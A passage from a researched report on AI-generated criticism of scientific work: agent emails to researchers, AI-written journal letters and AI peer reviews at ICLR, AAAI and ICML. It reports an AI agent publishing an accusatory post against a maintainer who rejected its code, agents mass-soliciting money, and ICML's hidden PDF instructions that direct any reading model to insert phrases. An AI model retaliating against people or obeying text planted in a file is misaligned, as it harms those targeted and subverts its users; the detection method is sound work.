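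None of these emails reported an error in the recipient's own published papers. In the most hostile case, an agent published a post accusing the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh of acting out of ego and fear of competition after he rejected its code, as The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports from his account. The agent had searched his past contributions for material to support the accusation. An agent could search a researcher's publications in the same way, although finding a real error is harder than writing an accusation.

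Friendly messages can also be a nuisance. On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent thanked the programmer Rob Pike for his decades of work, and Pike responded with a furious public post. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the post.

Jeff Sebo, a New York University academic who studies the possible moral status of AI, received about 40 emails from iLands agents in roughly a week in September 2026. He told 404 Media that nearly all of them opened by mentioning his research and that in most of them the agent asked for money, as a donation or as payment for work. The founder of iLands apologised to Sebo and said a review had found no platform instruction or human coordination behind the emails. Many agents had apparently picked him independently. The company added an unsubscribe link and said it was still working on rate limits and on ways to stop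 several agents from sending the same person similar messages.

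## AI-written letters and comments sent to journals

A letter to the editor is harder for authors to ignore than an email from an AI agent, because the journal may publish it whether or not they reply. If it does, the sender gains a publication. In the summer of 2025, two researchers received a letter so suspicious that they examined 20 years of journal correspondence.

### The letter about the malaria trial

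The two were Carlos Chaccour, a physician-scientist at the University of Navarra in Spain, and Matthew Rudd, a statistician at the University of the South in the United States. That July their team had published a malaria trial in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The trial, in coastal Kenya, tested ivermectin, a drug that can kill mosquitoes after they feed on treated people. According to *Letter Mills* (Maier, 2026), an essay on AI-written criticism, the rate of malaria infection was 26% lower in the ivermectin group than in the comparison group. The trial had 28,932 eligible participants, and Chaccour says it took six years and cost $25 million.

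Science's *Letters to scientific journals surge as ‘prolific debutante’ authors likely use AI* recounts that two days after Chaccour's paper was published, an editor at the journal forwarded him a well-written letter raising "robust objections". According to McGill Office for Science and Society's *Artificial Intelligence Sneaks Into Scientific Publications*, the writers complained that he had overlooked an important paper showing that mosquitoes become resistant to ivermectin, and they cited another as evidence that controlling malaria with ivermectin did not work. Chaccour had written both papers himself, and the letter misrepresented both.

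He and Rudd could therefore reject those two points from memory. Another malaria researcher would have had to find and read both papers, and a busy editor might have trusted the citations. The journal did not publish the letter.

The letter's last author was a physician in Qatar who had published no letters in 2024 and more than 80 in 2025, on 58 topics. Chaccour and Rudd wondered how many other people were doing the same.

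### Counting 730,000 letters

For *Robot pen pals*, Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues downloaded the records of all letters to the editor in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, from 2005 to September 2025, more than 730,000 in total. The yearly number peaked three times. A change in indexing explains the 2013 peak. The 2020 peak coincided with the pandemic, and the 2023 peak with the spread of generative AI.

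The team then looked for authors whose output had suddenly jumped. It found nearly 8,000 people who had been at the bottom of the productivity ranking for letters until 2022 and entered the top 5% in 2023–2025. *Science* calls them "prolific debutantes." They made up 3% of the authors active in those years, but their names were on 22% of the letters, almost 23,000 in total.

The fastest-growing group was people who published ten or more letters in the first year they published any. Pandey (2026) puts the increase in such authors at 376% in *The crisis of manufactured scholarship*, an editorial in a cancer surgery journal. One person published 234 letters in 2024 after none the year before. Chaccour also found the same group of authors writing to journals in cardiology, emergency medicine, endocrinology, gastroenterology, hepatology and immunology.

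The team used two statistics from economics to measure how concentrated letter writing had become. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone writes the same number of letters and approaches 1 if one person writes nearly all of them. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of each author's share of the letters, so one large share raises it more than many small ones with the same total. Both measures rose sharply from 2023.

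The 22% figure is weaker evidence that something changed than the growth in newcomers with ten or more letters. Dividing 23,000 letters among 8,000 people gives about three each in nearly three years. The true average must be higher, since several members of the group could sign the same letter, but most of them can hardly have worked at the pace of the physician in Qatar. A similar group would also appear in any three-year period, because new researchers start publishing every year and some of them write letters.

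General growth in letter writing doesn't explain it. Over the 20 years, the average author's output rose only from 1.16 letters a year to 1.34, and the number of journals that printed letters has been flat since 2022. Chaccour describes the result as "a zero-sum ecosystem of editorial attention", in which prolific newcomers crowd out everyone else. The falling share of letters by other authors fits that description but doesn't prove it. Their share would also fall if they published as many letters as before while the total grew, and the total was rising in 2023.

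### How much of the rise is AI

Chaccour's team inferred the role of AI mainly from the timing, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and from a case study. They did not test most of the letters for AI text because running a detector on so many would have been too difficult. In the case study, they ran 81 letters by the physician in Qatar through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and the average score was 80 on a 100-point scale. For comparison, they tested 74 letters that another prolific writer had published in the late 2000s, and all of them scored zero.

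The comparison shows that Pangram doesn't flag old letters just because one person wrote a lot of them, but it can't show that the physician's letters were unusual for 2025. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) reports that by the end of that year, 89% of open-access biomedical papers contained an excess of words that language models favour. Recent letters by people who write only one or two would have been a more useful control group.

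Asking a model to find fault with a paper produces an AI critique, but asking it to correct the English in a criticism does not. Monnerat (2026), in *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI*, points out that Kobak's method can't distinguish a grammar fix from ghostwriting. Monnerat also reports that 37% of 2025 papers from countries where most people are native English speakers showed signs of AI writing, compared with 72% of papers from elsewhere. Some of the newly prolific letter writers come from developing countries where English is not the main language. A few of them may have had good criticisms for years and only recently found an easy way to write them up.

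Detectors also have trouble distinguishing letters written by AI from human drafts that AI has heavily edited. *Does a Human-drafted Letter Edited by Chat Generative Pre-Trained Transformer Escape Detection* describes a test of four letters on five free detectors. A human-written letter and one that ChatGPT had lightly edited both scored 0% on all five. A human draft that ChatGPT had thoroughly reworked scored 89% to 100%. The letter that ChatGPT had written from scratch scored 60% to 100%, and two detectors rated it less likely to be AI-written than the reworked draft. Four letters are too few to give reliable error rates, but the test shows that an editor can't tell from a high score who thought of the criticism.

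People also published letters in bulk before they had AI. Pandey mentions an author, profiled by Retraction Watch, who published more than 500 letters in one year before the AI boom. A newer case is still open. In December 2026, Retraction Watch's *An author has published 137 letters this year* (2026) reported that two journals were investigating a man who had averaged a letter every other day for the first nine months of the year. A frequent coauthor had signed at least 79 of his publications. That pace is suspicious, but it isn't by itself evidence of AI use.

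The timing, the jump in newcomers and the case study together make it likely that AI drove much of the increase. This evidence isn't enough to estimate how many of the 23,000 letters a model wrote or how many were wrong. Nobody has checked a random sample of the letters for accuracy.

### A letter that came with a no-AI statement

*An Emerging Issue in Journal Publishing* (Morley, Kost and colleagues, 2025) describes a letter that the editors of *PRiMER*, a journal about education in primary care, examined closely. It arrived in the summer of 2025, a few weeks after the paper it criticised was published. The editor in chief noticed it because it was more critical and incisive than letters about peer-reviewed papers usually are. Many such letters pick out a single issue or add a perspective, but this one went through the study's limitations, which the paper had already listed.

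*PRiMER* requires authors to state that they did not use generative AI to create the content, and these authors had made that statement. The editors ran the letter through three detectors, which estimated that between 46% and 100% of it was AI-generated. They then looked up the authors' profiles on ORCID, a register of researchers and their publications, and found nearly 100 highly critical letters across a broad range of fields and research methods.

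The detector scores are the weaker part of this evidence. Two of the three tools, QuillBot and GPTZero, were among those that scored the reworked human draft at 89% or more. If the *PRiMER* authors had written their own draft and asked a chatbot to rewrite it, the result might have scored just as high, and they might still have believed their statement was true. The publication record is harder to explain without AI use, because few people have the expertise to criticise studies in so many fields.

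The most typical fault of these letters may be that they repeat a paper's own limitations. This is awkward for an editor because nothing in such a letter is false. Morley and colleagues point out that all papers are flawed. A letter is useful if it identifies a flaw that the authors missed or did not disclose. Pandey complains about stock statistical objections, such as criticising wide confidence intervals in a study of a tumour too rare to provide enough patients for narrow ones. Another of his examples appears to concern a comment on a paper he co-wrote, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

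The disclosure rule did not help *PRiMER* and seems to have worked badly elsewhere too. The physician in Qatar declared AI use in 13 of the 81 letters that Chaccour's team tested. Disclosing AI use invites a closer look, and denying it carries little risk because a detector score is too uncertain to prove the denial false.

### Why a short letter is worth sending

Writers of the emails in the previous section had little to gain unless the recipient replied or paid, but a letter writer benefits just from being published. Most biomedical journals submit letters to the same indexes as research articles, so a 200-word comment can appear in an author's publication list alongside a trial that took years. Hiring and promotion committees often count publications, and some may not check what kind they are. Letters can also be cited and raise an author's *h*-index.

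In April 2023, the editors of four orthopaedic journals warned in *Artificial Intelligence Applications and Scholarly Publication in Orthopaedic Surgery* (Leopold, Haddad and colleagues, 2023) that ChatGPT could write letters that were extremely difficult to tell from human ones.

Letters, comments and editorials made up 58% of what the journal *Neurosurgical Review* published from January to October 2024, according to an investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch. More than 80% of the commentaries came from South Asian countries, compared with under 20% of the research and review articles (Science Chronicle, 2025). The journal stopped accepting letters and commentaries in autumn 2024. Between the start of 2025 and February, it retracted 129 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *As Springer Nature journal clears AI papers, one university’s retractions rise drastically* (2025). The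 most common affiliation was Saveetha University in Chennai, India.

A few authors accounted for many of the retractions. Science Chronicle found one author on 29 of 37 retracted papers and another on 31 of 33. The publisher said it retracted the papers for undisclosed AI text, not for false criticism. A later *Retraction Note* (2026), for a review article in the same journal, states that the papers arrived "over a short space of time" and showed strong indications of AI-generated text. One of the review's two authors said they both disagreed with the retraction.

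Most of the letters in Chaccour's study appeared in less famous journals. The prolific debutantes published in 1,930 journals. *The Lancet* printed 175 of their letters and *The New England Journal of Medicine* 122, together about 1.3% of the total. Most of these authors probably cared more about the number of publications than the journal's name.

### Letter mills and formal comments

In an essay published in December 2026, Andreas Maier argues that a famous name could be worth pursuing too. Maier adapts the idea of a paper mill to define a "letter mill", which collects real papers, uses AI to generate plausible criticism without checking it properly, and tries to get the criticism published while the original authors do much of the checking. A letter mill doesn't need to invent data because it works from other people's papers.

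He illustrates the danger with a hypothetical doctoral researcher who has just published in a prestigious journal. The next morning, the researcher receives a polite email about a formal comment alleging a fundamental flaw in the paper. The sender has noticed a detail that the paper doesn't spell out, filled it in with an assumption and had an AI work out the consequences. The sender also objects to code in a public repository that the researcher hasn't updated since first submitting the paper, assuming without checking that this code produced the published results.

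Maier points out that a mathematical derivation can be correct and still not apply to the study. Suppose a paper reports results for 400 clinic visits and doesn't say how many patients there were. A critic assumes 100 patients with four visits each. Visits by the same patient tend to resemble each other, so the paper's uncertainty estimates would be too small, and the critic can prove this with several lines of correct algebra. If every visit was by a different patient, the objection is wrong. An outside reader could check the algebra but would need the authors to say how many patients they had.

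The procedure for these comments gives the authors an early role. At *Nature*, as Maier describes the rules for Matters Arising, it runs as follows:

1. The critic sends the original authors a detailed account of the concerns before submitting anything to the journal.
2. If the authors can't be reached, the critic can report this and submit anyway. *Nature* gives no response after two weeks as an example.
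3. Editors screen the comment and decide whether to take it further.
4. If they do, they send it to the original authors for a formal response. The format also includes peer review.
5. If the journal publishes the exchange, it links it to the original article.

The authors therefore hear from the critic before an editor sees the claim. Other journals have a similar first step. eLife asks critics for evidence that they tried to resolve the matter with the original authors, ideally the email thread. It also requires critiques within one year of publication, while *Science* allows three months and *PNAS* six. *Nature* and *Cell* have no time limit, so a critic can raise an objection years later, when the student who ran the analysis may have left.

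Critics have good reasons to contact the authors first. An answer such as "every visit was by a different patient" can end a dispute in one line, without an editor or reviewer spending any time on it. Authors also dislike learning about an accusation in public, as the statcheck dispute showed. The rule works well when each critic has spent days on the paper before writing, but badly when a critic can generate 50 objections in an afternoon, because the authors then become the first people to check them.

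It is unclear whether anybody is mass-producing formal comments with AI. The documented cases involve letters and commentaries, which are shorter and often skip peer review. A letter mill would have a harder time getting published in *Nature*, which publishes relatively few challenges to its papers. But counting published comments would not show the burden on authors, who have to deal with a critic's first email even if the critic never submits the comment or the editor rejects it at once. Journals don't know about those emails unless somebody tells them.

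### What it costs a junior author

No study has measured how long authors spend responding to approaches like this. The work in Maier's example would include finding the version of the code that produced the published results, rerunning part of the analysis, asking coauthors what they remember and writing a reply that a supervisor is willing to sign. Twenty hours, or a quarter of the working time in two weeks, seems a reasonable guess for a serious allegation.

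Screening comments before contacting authors could save researchers time. Suppose a letter mill contacts 100 research teams and then submits all 100 comments to journals. Each team spends 20 hours on the first email, or 2,000 hours in total. Editors then reject 90 of the comments at the first screening, so 90 teams have spent 1,800 hours on objections that editors did not consider worth reviewing. If editors had screened the comments first, at an hour each, they would have spent 100 hours and the ten remaining teams 200. This example is too favourable to editors in one respect, because they would make more mistakes without hearing from the authors. They would also have to do work that the authors now do for them.

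Authors could spend less time on these critiques by sending a short answer or none. A senior professor may feel safe doing that, but a doctoral student has less experience judging which threats are serious and may be relying on one paper to finish a thesis or find a job. Ignoring the email doesn't stop the critic from submitting a critique to the journal, and the student doesn't know what the editor will think of it.

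The worst outcome is retraction. *Nature*'s publisher allows it when a problem substantially undermines the integrity of the work, and editors who receive a serious concern can ask for the original data. Ordinary criticism rarely leads to retraction, and very few of the critiques in Hardwicke and colleagues' sample led even to a correction. A student whose result is sound has little reason to expect a retraction but may still spend weeks worrying about one.

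If the comment is published, a lasting public dispute is more likely than a retraction. Because the journal links the exchange to the article, a future employer who looks up the paper will find the challenge next to it. A good reply can limit the damage and may show that the student knows the subject well. But readers who see only the comment's title will know that somebody objected without knowing who was right. Pandey similarly worries that clinicians may take letters published without a reply at face value.

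Many junior researchers also benefit from writing letters. Pandey cites evidence that letters help medical trainees develop critical thinking, and notes that statisticians may legitimately publish many of them. A doctoral student without data or funding can still find an error in a major trial and publish a letter about it. If editors respond to AI by trusting only well-known authors, they will exclude some of the people whom letter mills harm.

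AI may save authors work when they answer a critique, but some of that work then falls to the editor. Experts quoted in *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, say that researchers accused of fraud now send long rebuttals written almost entirely by AI. An editor could receive an AI-written critique and an AI-written rebuttal, and would still have to find out what happened in the study.

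### What journals have changed

*Neurosurgical Review* made the most drastic change, closing its letters and commentaries section in 2024. That protected its editors' time but also shut out genuine critics. Letters have sometimes mattered a great deal. According to the McGill office, the first warning that thalidomide caused severe birth defects came in a 1961 letter to *The Lancet* from the obstetrician William McBride.

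*Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* received 43 letters in the first half of 2025, more than in any previous full year, and an AI detector flagged 21 of them. Seth Leopold, the journal's editor in chief, told *Science* that the flagged letters tended to repeat limitations already stated in the papers and "all have the same paragraph structure, like a middle school essay". The journal still accepts letters, but when a detector flags a submission, the editors now ask the author for a quotation from each cited source that supports the claim.

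The quotation requirement would have caught the malaria letter, because neither of Chaccour's papers contained a sentence to quote. It also makes sensible use of the detector, since nobody rejects a letter on the score alone and an honest author who is wrongly flagged spends perhaps an hour looking up passages. Checking the quotations adds work for a small editorial staff. The requirement doesn't stop a letter that cites its sources correctly and makes a pointless objection.

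The *World Journal of Surgical Oncology*, where Pandey's editorial appeared, sends every letter through the same peer review as a research article and publishes very few. Its submission system can't attach a letter to the paper it criticises or automatically invite the authors to respond, so staff do both by hand. Pandey wants all journals to publish a criticism and the authors' reply together. That would be fairer to readers, but authors would have to write more replies.

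The publisher of *The New England Journal of Medicine* is testing ways to identify AI-generated content and pressing authors to disclose it, according to the Chinese report. Broader proposals, such as limiting how many letters one person may submit, go beyond what most of these journals have done.

Individual journals also have trouble seeing the pattern. The author in Retraction Watch's December report spread his 137 letters across 108 journals, so a typical editor would have received one or two and had no reason to be alarmed. The *PRiMER* editors found the nearly 100 earlier letters only because they were already suspicious and looked the authors up.

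## AI reviews at two conferences: undisclosed at ICLR 2026, labelled at AAAI-26

A journal editor can reject an AI-written letter before its target sees it, but conference authors usually have to deal with whatever their reviewers send. The main AI conferences review full papers and are about as prestigious as journals, so a few reviews can decide whether months of work get published. Authors ask for criticism when they submit a paper, but most expect it to come from a person.

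Two large conferences tested that expectation in late 2025. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), reviewers appear to have submitted thousands of AI-written reviews as their own. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave every paper in full review one labelled AI review.

### The 21% estimate

Graham Neubig, an AI researcher, received ICLR reviews that he found "very verbose with lots of bullet points". They called for analyses that reviewers of AI papers don't normally request. According to Glasswings' *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), a repost of a *Nature* report, Neubig offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan all the conference's papers and reviews for AI text. The head of Pangram Labs, the company whose detector Chaccour's team used on journal letters, answered the next day. ICLR publishes its reviews,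 so Pangram could download them all.

Emi (2025) reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that Pangram classed 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. The company used a new model called EditLens, which estimates how much AI contributed to a text and sorts it into one of five classes, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated.

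Pangram measured the error rate on ICLR reviews from 2022, written before ChatGPT existed. EditLens classed about 1 in 1,000 of them as lightly edited by AI, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated. The 21% therefore probably includes very few reviews that a person wrote without AI. But it may include human drafts that a chatbot rewrote, which detectors also have difficulty classifying in journal letters. Pangram can't use the 2022 reviews to measure how often EditLens makes that mistake, because hardly anyone was rewriting reviews with a chatbot then.

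*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested several detectors on human reviews that a language model had polished. Pangram's detector flagged none of the purely human reviews, but all the detectors performed poorly on the polished ones. According to the study, the 21% probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement. *SnapJudge* (2026) found the same pattern with three other detectors.

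The difference matters because ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Emi doesn't report how many of the flagged reviewers disclosed using it. The number of reviews that broke the rules could be well below 15,899, but it would be under 1,000 only if more than 93% of the flagged reviews were polished or disclosed.

Pangram also had a commercial reason to find a large problem. Its announcement advertised the coming release of EditLens and called on conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. But it published its label for every review online, where authors and other researchers could check it.

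### Forty questions and a slightly higher score

One author complained of a review containing 40 AI-generated questions. Emi describes other typical requests, such as a larger test set, more examples or another ablation much like those already in the paper. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. Each request sounds reasonable, but meeting it can take days of computing. Many authors had probably asked a chatbot to criticise their draft before submitting it, so they had already seen the obvious objections.

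The reviews flagged as fully AI-generated also had a higher average score, 4.4 compared with about 4.1 for fully human ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Emi concludes that reviewers were using AI to judge the papers as well as to write the reviews. The gap is consistent with that explanation, but reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more lenient anyway.

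AI help can also make a hostile review worse. In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, a researcher describes receiving "almost certainly an LLM-amplified hostile review" at another conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The researcher had also reviewed for ICML under its policy allowing some AI use and won a reviewing award.

ICLR's organisers responded the day after Pangram's announcement. ICLR (2025) told authors to send their area chairs evidence of false claims or invented references. Area chairs are senior researchers who oversee a group of papers and recommend which to accept. Reviewers who submitted very poor reviews could have their own submissions rejected.

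The organisers then ran two detectors on all the reviews and emailed area chairs about any that both flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs were to treat the flag as one sign of low quality. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* explains that the organisers did not want to penalise reviewers who had used AI to write up sound judgements. Reviewers with repeated low-quality reviews would lose their place in future years. The retrospective gives no figures for how many reviews both detectors flagged or how many reviewers were removed.

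Requiring two detectors and a human decision reduces the risk of a false accusation, but it gives more work to area chairs, who already had an unusually heavy load. During the discussion period, someone exploited a security flaw to release the identities of many authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and collusion followed. The organisers reset every score to its pre-discussion value and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. If an author had persuaded a reviewer to drop a weak AI-written objection, the author now depended on the new area chair to notice.

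### One labelled review for every AAAI paper

AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system they built to review the 22,977 papers that reached full review. It worked in four steps:

1. Software converted each PDF into text with readable equations and tables, because the model had misread them in early tests.
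2. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined the paper in five stages: its story (the problem and main claims), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check evaluations and correctness, and search the web for related published work to judge significance.
3. GPT-5 combined its findings into a draft, compared the draft with the paper to find unsupported claims, and revised it.
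4. A second model looked for offensive language, bias, missing parts and details that revealed the authors' identities. The team inspected every review it flagged.

The system finished all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper. OpenAI, a conference sponsor, donated the computing credits. The team also checked 100 of the reviews for invented references. Among 1,356 citations, it found one error, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

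Each AI review appeared beside at least two human reviews in the first phase. It contained no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer, but senior committee members could use it when deciding which papers advanced to the second phase. Only authors whose papers advanced could reply, so any mistakes in the AI review of a paper rejected in the first phase went unanswered.

### What participants thought

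Biswas and colleagues attached an optional questionnaire to the reviews and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews were rated better than human ones for identifying technical errors (by 0.67), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and overall thoroughness (0.48). They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

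Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to answer.

Another problem with the comparison to human reviews is that authors filled in 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors judge all reviews more harshly than committee members do, the combined averages make AI look better than it was. When the team compared the ratings separately for each group, the preference for AI was weaker among committee members.

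Respondents' written comments explain some of the low ratings. They most often complained that the AI misjudged a paper's novelty and importance. Others objected to nitpicking and to reviews so long that they created extra work. One author wrote that the AI review raised almost all the necessary concerns but leaned towards "exhaustive checklists" without saying which problems mattered most. The team says a length limit would easily fix the verbosity, but shorter reviews would help only if the system kept the important points, which respondents thought it was bad at identifying.

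### The planted errors

To test the system on known errors, Biswas and colleagues had a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, insert 783 errors into copies of 120 papers from the previous AAAI conference. They compared the full system with a single prompt asking for a review. A model judged whether each review had found the planted error, and human checkers agreed with 39 of 40 sampled judgements.

Two people also examined 35 of the planted errors to decide whether a reviewer ought to raise them.

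| Kind of error | Caught by single prompt | Caught by full system | Sampled errors both checkers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The extra stages clearly helped. But the checkers agreed that nine of the 35 sampled errors were too minor to mention and disagreed about another four. The system therefore got credit for catching some things that an author would call nitpicks. Like Litvak's test on psychology papers, this test also did not measure false positives.

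Human reviewers can miss even serious planted errors. Slides from NeurIPS, another large AI conference, describe an experiment in which researchers put one major error into each of three versions of a paper and collected 79 reviews through a real conference. Only one reviewer found the error (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The papers and errors differed from AAAI's, so the detection rates are not directly comparable, but the human rate is low enough to make an extra technical check attractive.

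### Who does the extra work

Authors have to answer weak objections because the reviewer who raised them may also be scoring the paper. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* that authors at ICLR 2025 wrote an average of about 800 words in reply to each review in the control group. If authors had answered all 15,899 flagged reviews at ICLR 2026 at that length, they would have written nearly 13 million words. Some withdrew their papers instead of replying.

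AAAI-26's AI reviews gave no score, so authors could more safely ignore trivial points. Leaving serious-sounding criticisms unanswered was still risky, because the people deciding on the paper could read them.

The AI review gave AAAI's human reviewers and senior committee members another report to read. About 14% of those who answered the survey said it changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. If each person spent five minutes reading it, that is 36 minutes for each person whose view changed. This would be a good use of time if the changes were correct, but the survey could not show whether they were.

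Area chairs have to decide how much weight to give each review. If a reviewer says that a paper lacks an important comparison, the area chair can ask why it matters, but a reviewer who pasted the objection from a chatbot may not know. Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML 2026 reviewers anonymously and found that 83% of those who used AI said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews, while 17% did not.

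Because AAAI labelled its AI reviews, area chairs could at least tell that no person had vouched for them, whereas at ICLR they might have mistaken a chatbot's opinion for an expert's. But somebody still has to check a labelled review. Wang, Li and colleagues (*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, 2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that safeguards often shift work and risk to somebody else.

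### A trial of AI suggestions

AI can also criticise a review before the paper's author sees it. Thakkar and colleagues tried this at ICLR 2025, where they randomly selected half of about 45,000 reviews for feedback. Their system used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. One stage removed nitpicks to avoid annoying reviewers. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

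Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% updated their reviews, compared with 9% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. The team had chosen these reviews from reviewers who adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't describe the average reviewer. Being selected for feedback lengthened reviews by about 14 words on average.

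Reviewers adopted about 18% of the suggestions, so the rest never reached an author. This is a large advantage over sending AI criticism directly to authors, although reviewers had to do the filtering. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received the feedback. These reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to judge the paper.

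Authors wrote 48 more words per review, an increase of 6%, when the reviewer had been selected for feedback. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, and clearer criticism may well deserve a fuller answer, but longer replies are also more work for authors. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

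### A trial of a ban

ICML 2026 tested whether banning AI in peer review made a difference. One policy prohibited reviewers from using language models. The other let them use AI to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The organisers randomly moved 10% of the papers whose authors accepted either policy to the ban.

Kim and colleagues found that the choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Roughly half of the difference in ratings disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length, so area chairs may partly have been rewarding longer reviews.

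In the anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use. They commonly cited heavy workloads and uncertainty about what was allowed.

This makes the trial a better test of the policies than of AI itself. In a second comparison, the organisers randomly assigned reviewers to a policy and looked at papers with reviewers from both groups. In a sample of these reviews, Pangram's detector classed 48% of those under the ban as human-written and 35% of those under the permissive policy, a gap of 13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in paper scores was about −0.07 to 0.07 on a six-point scale. If the policy affected scores only by changing those 13% of reviews, AI could still have raised or lowered the scores in them by about half a point.

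The policies changed behaviour much more when any use of AI is counted. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported some use, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. Dividing by that gap instead limits the average effect on scores to about a tenth of a point. AI help with reading and polishing therefore probably has little effect on scores, but the trial provides less evidence about reviews written by AI.

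To catch reviewers who ignored the ban, ICML also hid instructions in each PDF telling any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its output. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference caught 398 reviewers who were also authors and rejected 497 of their papers. The method flagged around 1.5% of reviews under the ban. It could only catch reviewers who gave the file to a model and left both phrases in the review.

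### Should conferences automate reviews now?

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a May 2026 position paper by Baumann, Pei and colleagues, argues that current AI systems should not produce reviews. It sets two minimum conditions: an AI reviewer must preserve the variety of opinions that human reviewers provide, and authors must not be able to raise a paper's score without improving the science.

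They tested the first condition by generating new AI reviews of 60 ICLR papers. They used software to turn each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then measured how similar the lists were. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 when AI wrote them and 0.81 when ICLR's human reviewers did. AI reviewers also repeated phrases across unrelated papers, with one GPT model using "if not, can you comment on" for 13% of them. The gap was much smaller among reviews actually submitted to ICLR, where the average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for those flagged as fully AI-generated and 0.467 for the rest.

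For the second condition, Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite the papers without new experiments, at about 25 cents each. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. Some rewrites may have made a paper clearer, which would justify a slightly higher score, but most of the changes were stylistic, and most of the more substantive ones were interpretations that the experiments did not support.

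The position paper also reports that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. The comparison is biased towards human scores because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging several scores reduces noise. Area chairs also knew which reviews had been flagged by both of ICLR's detectors and could discount them.

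A better argument is that reviews from the same model share errors. Human reviewers make many mistakes, but they tend to make different ones, which partly cancel out when an area chair combines their reviews. If the same model reviews every paper, it misses the same kinds of problems across the whole conference, and a trick that fools it once works for everybody.

Biswas and colleagues had published their case for AI reviews the month before, so it doesn't answer the position paper directly, but it addresses some of these concerns. AAAI added one AI review to the human ones without replacing any of them, and the AI review had no score for authors to inflate. The team argues that AI can provide a consistent technical check as conferences recruit ever more reviewers, some of them inexperienced. AAAI's committee had nearly tripled in a year to more than 28,000 people. Almost half of the committee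 members who responded said the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and the team treats the two kinds of review as complementary.

Neither paper recommends replacing human reviewers now, so the two are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree more about what a conference should establish before it shows AI reviews to people making decisions. Baumann and colleagues want an acceptable false-positive rate, which AAAI's planted-error test did not measure. They also want conferences to publish their prompts so outsiders can examine the system. Biswas and colleagues withheld theirs because authors could use them to tailor papers to the AI. Withholding them would protect a future pilot from some manipulation, but it makes the system harder to check.

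Researchers are divided too. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 54% supported some kind of pilot with labelled AI reviews at ICML and 30% opposed it. The largest group of supporters wanted authors to opt in. Baumann and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

Two other conferences designed more cautious experiments for 2026. NeurIPS planned to compare reviewers working without AI, with open-ended AI help and with more structured AI help, and to have area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which group each came from. The language-processing conference EMNLP chose to show AI reviews only to authors who had opted in, after they had finished replying to their human reviewers. The AI reviews play no part in the acceptance decision, so an author can ignore a bad criticism without risking the paper.

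## How often AI criticisms are right when experts grade them

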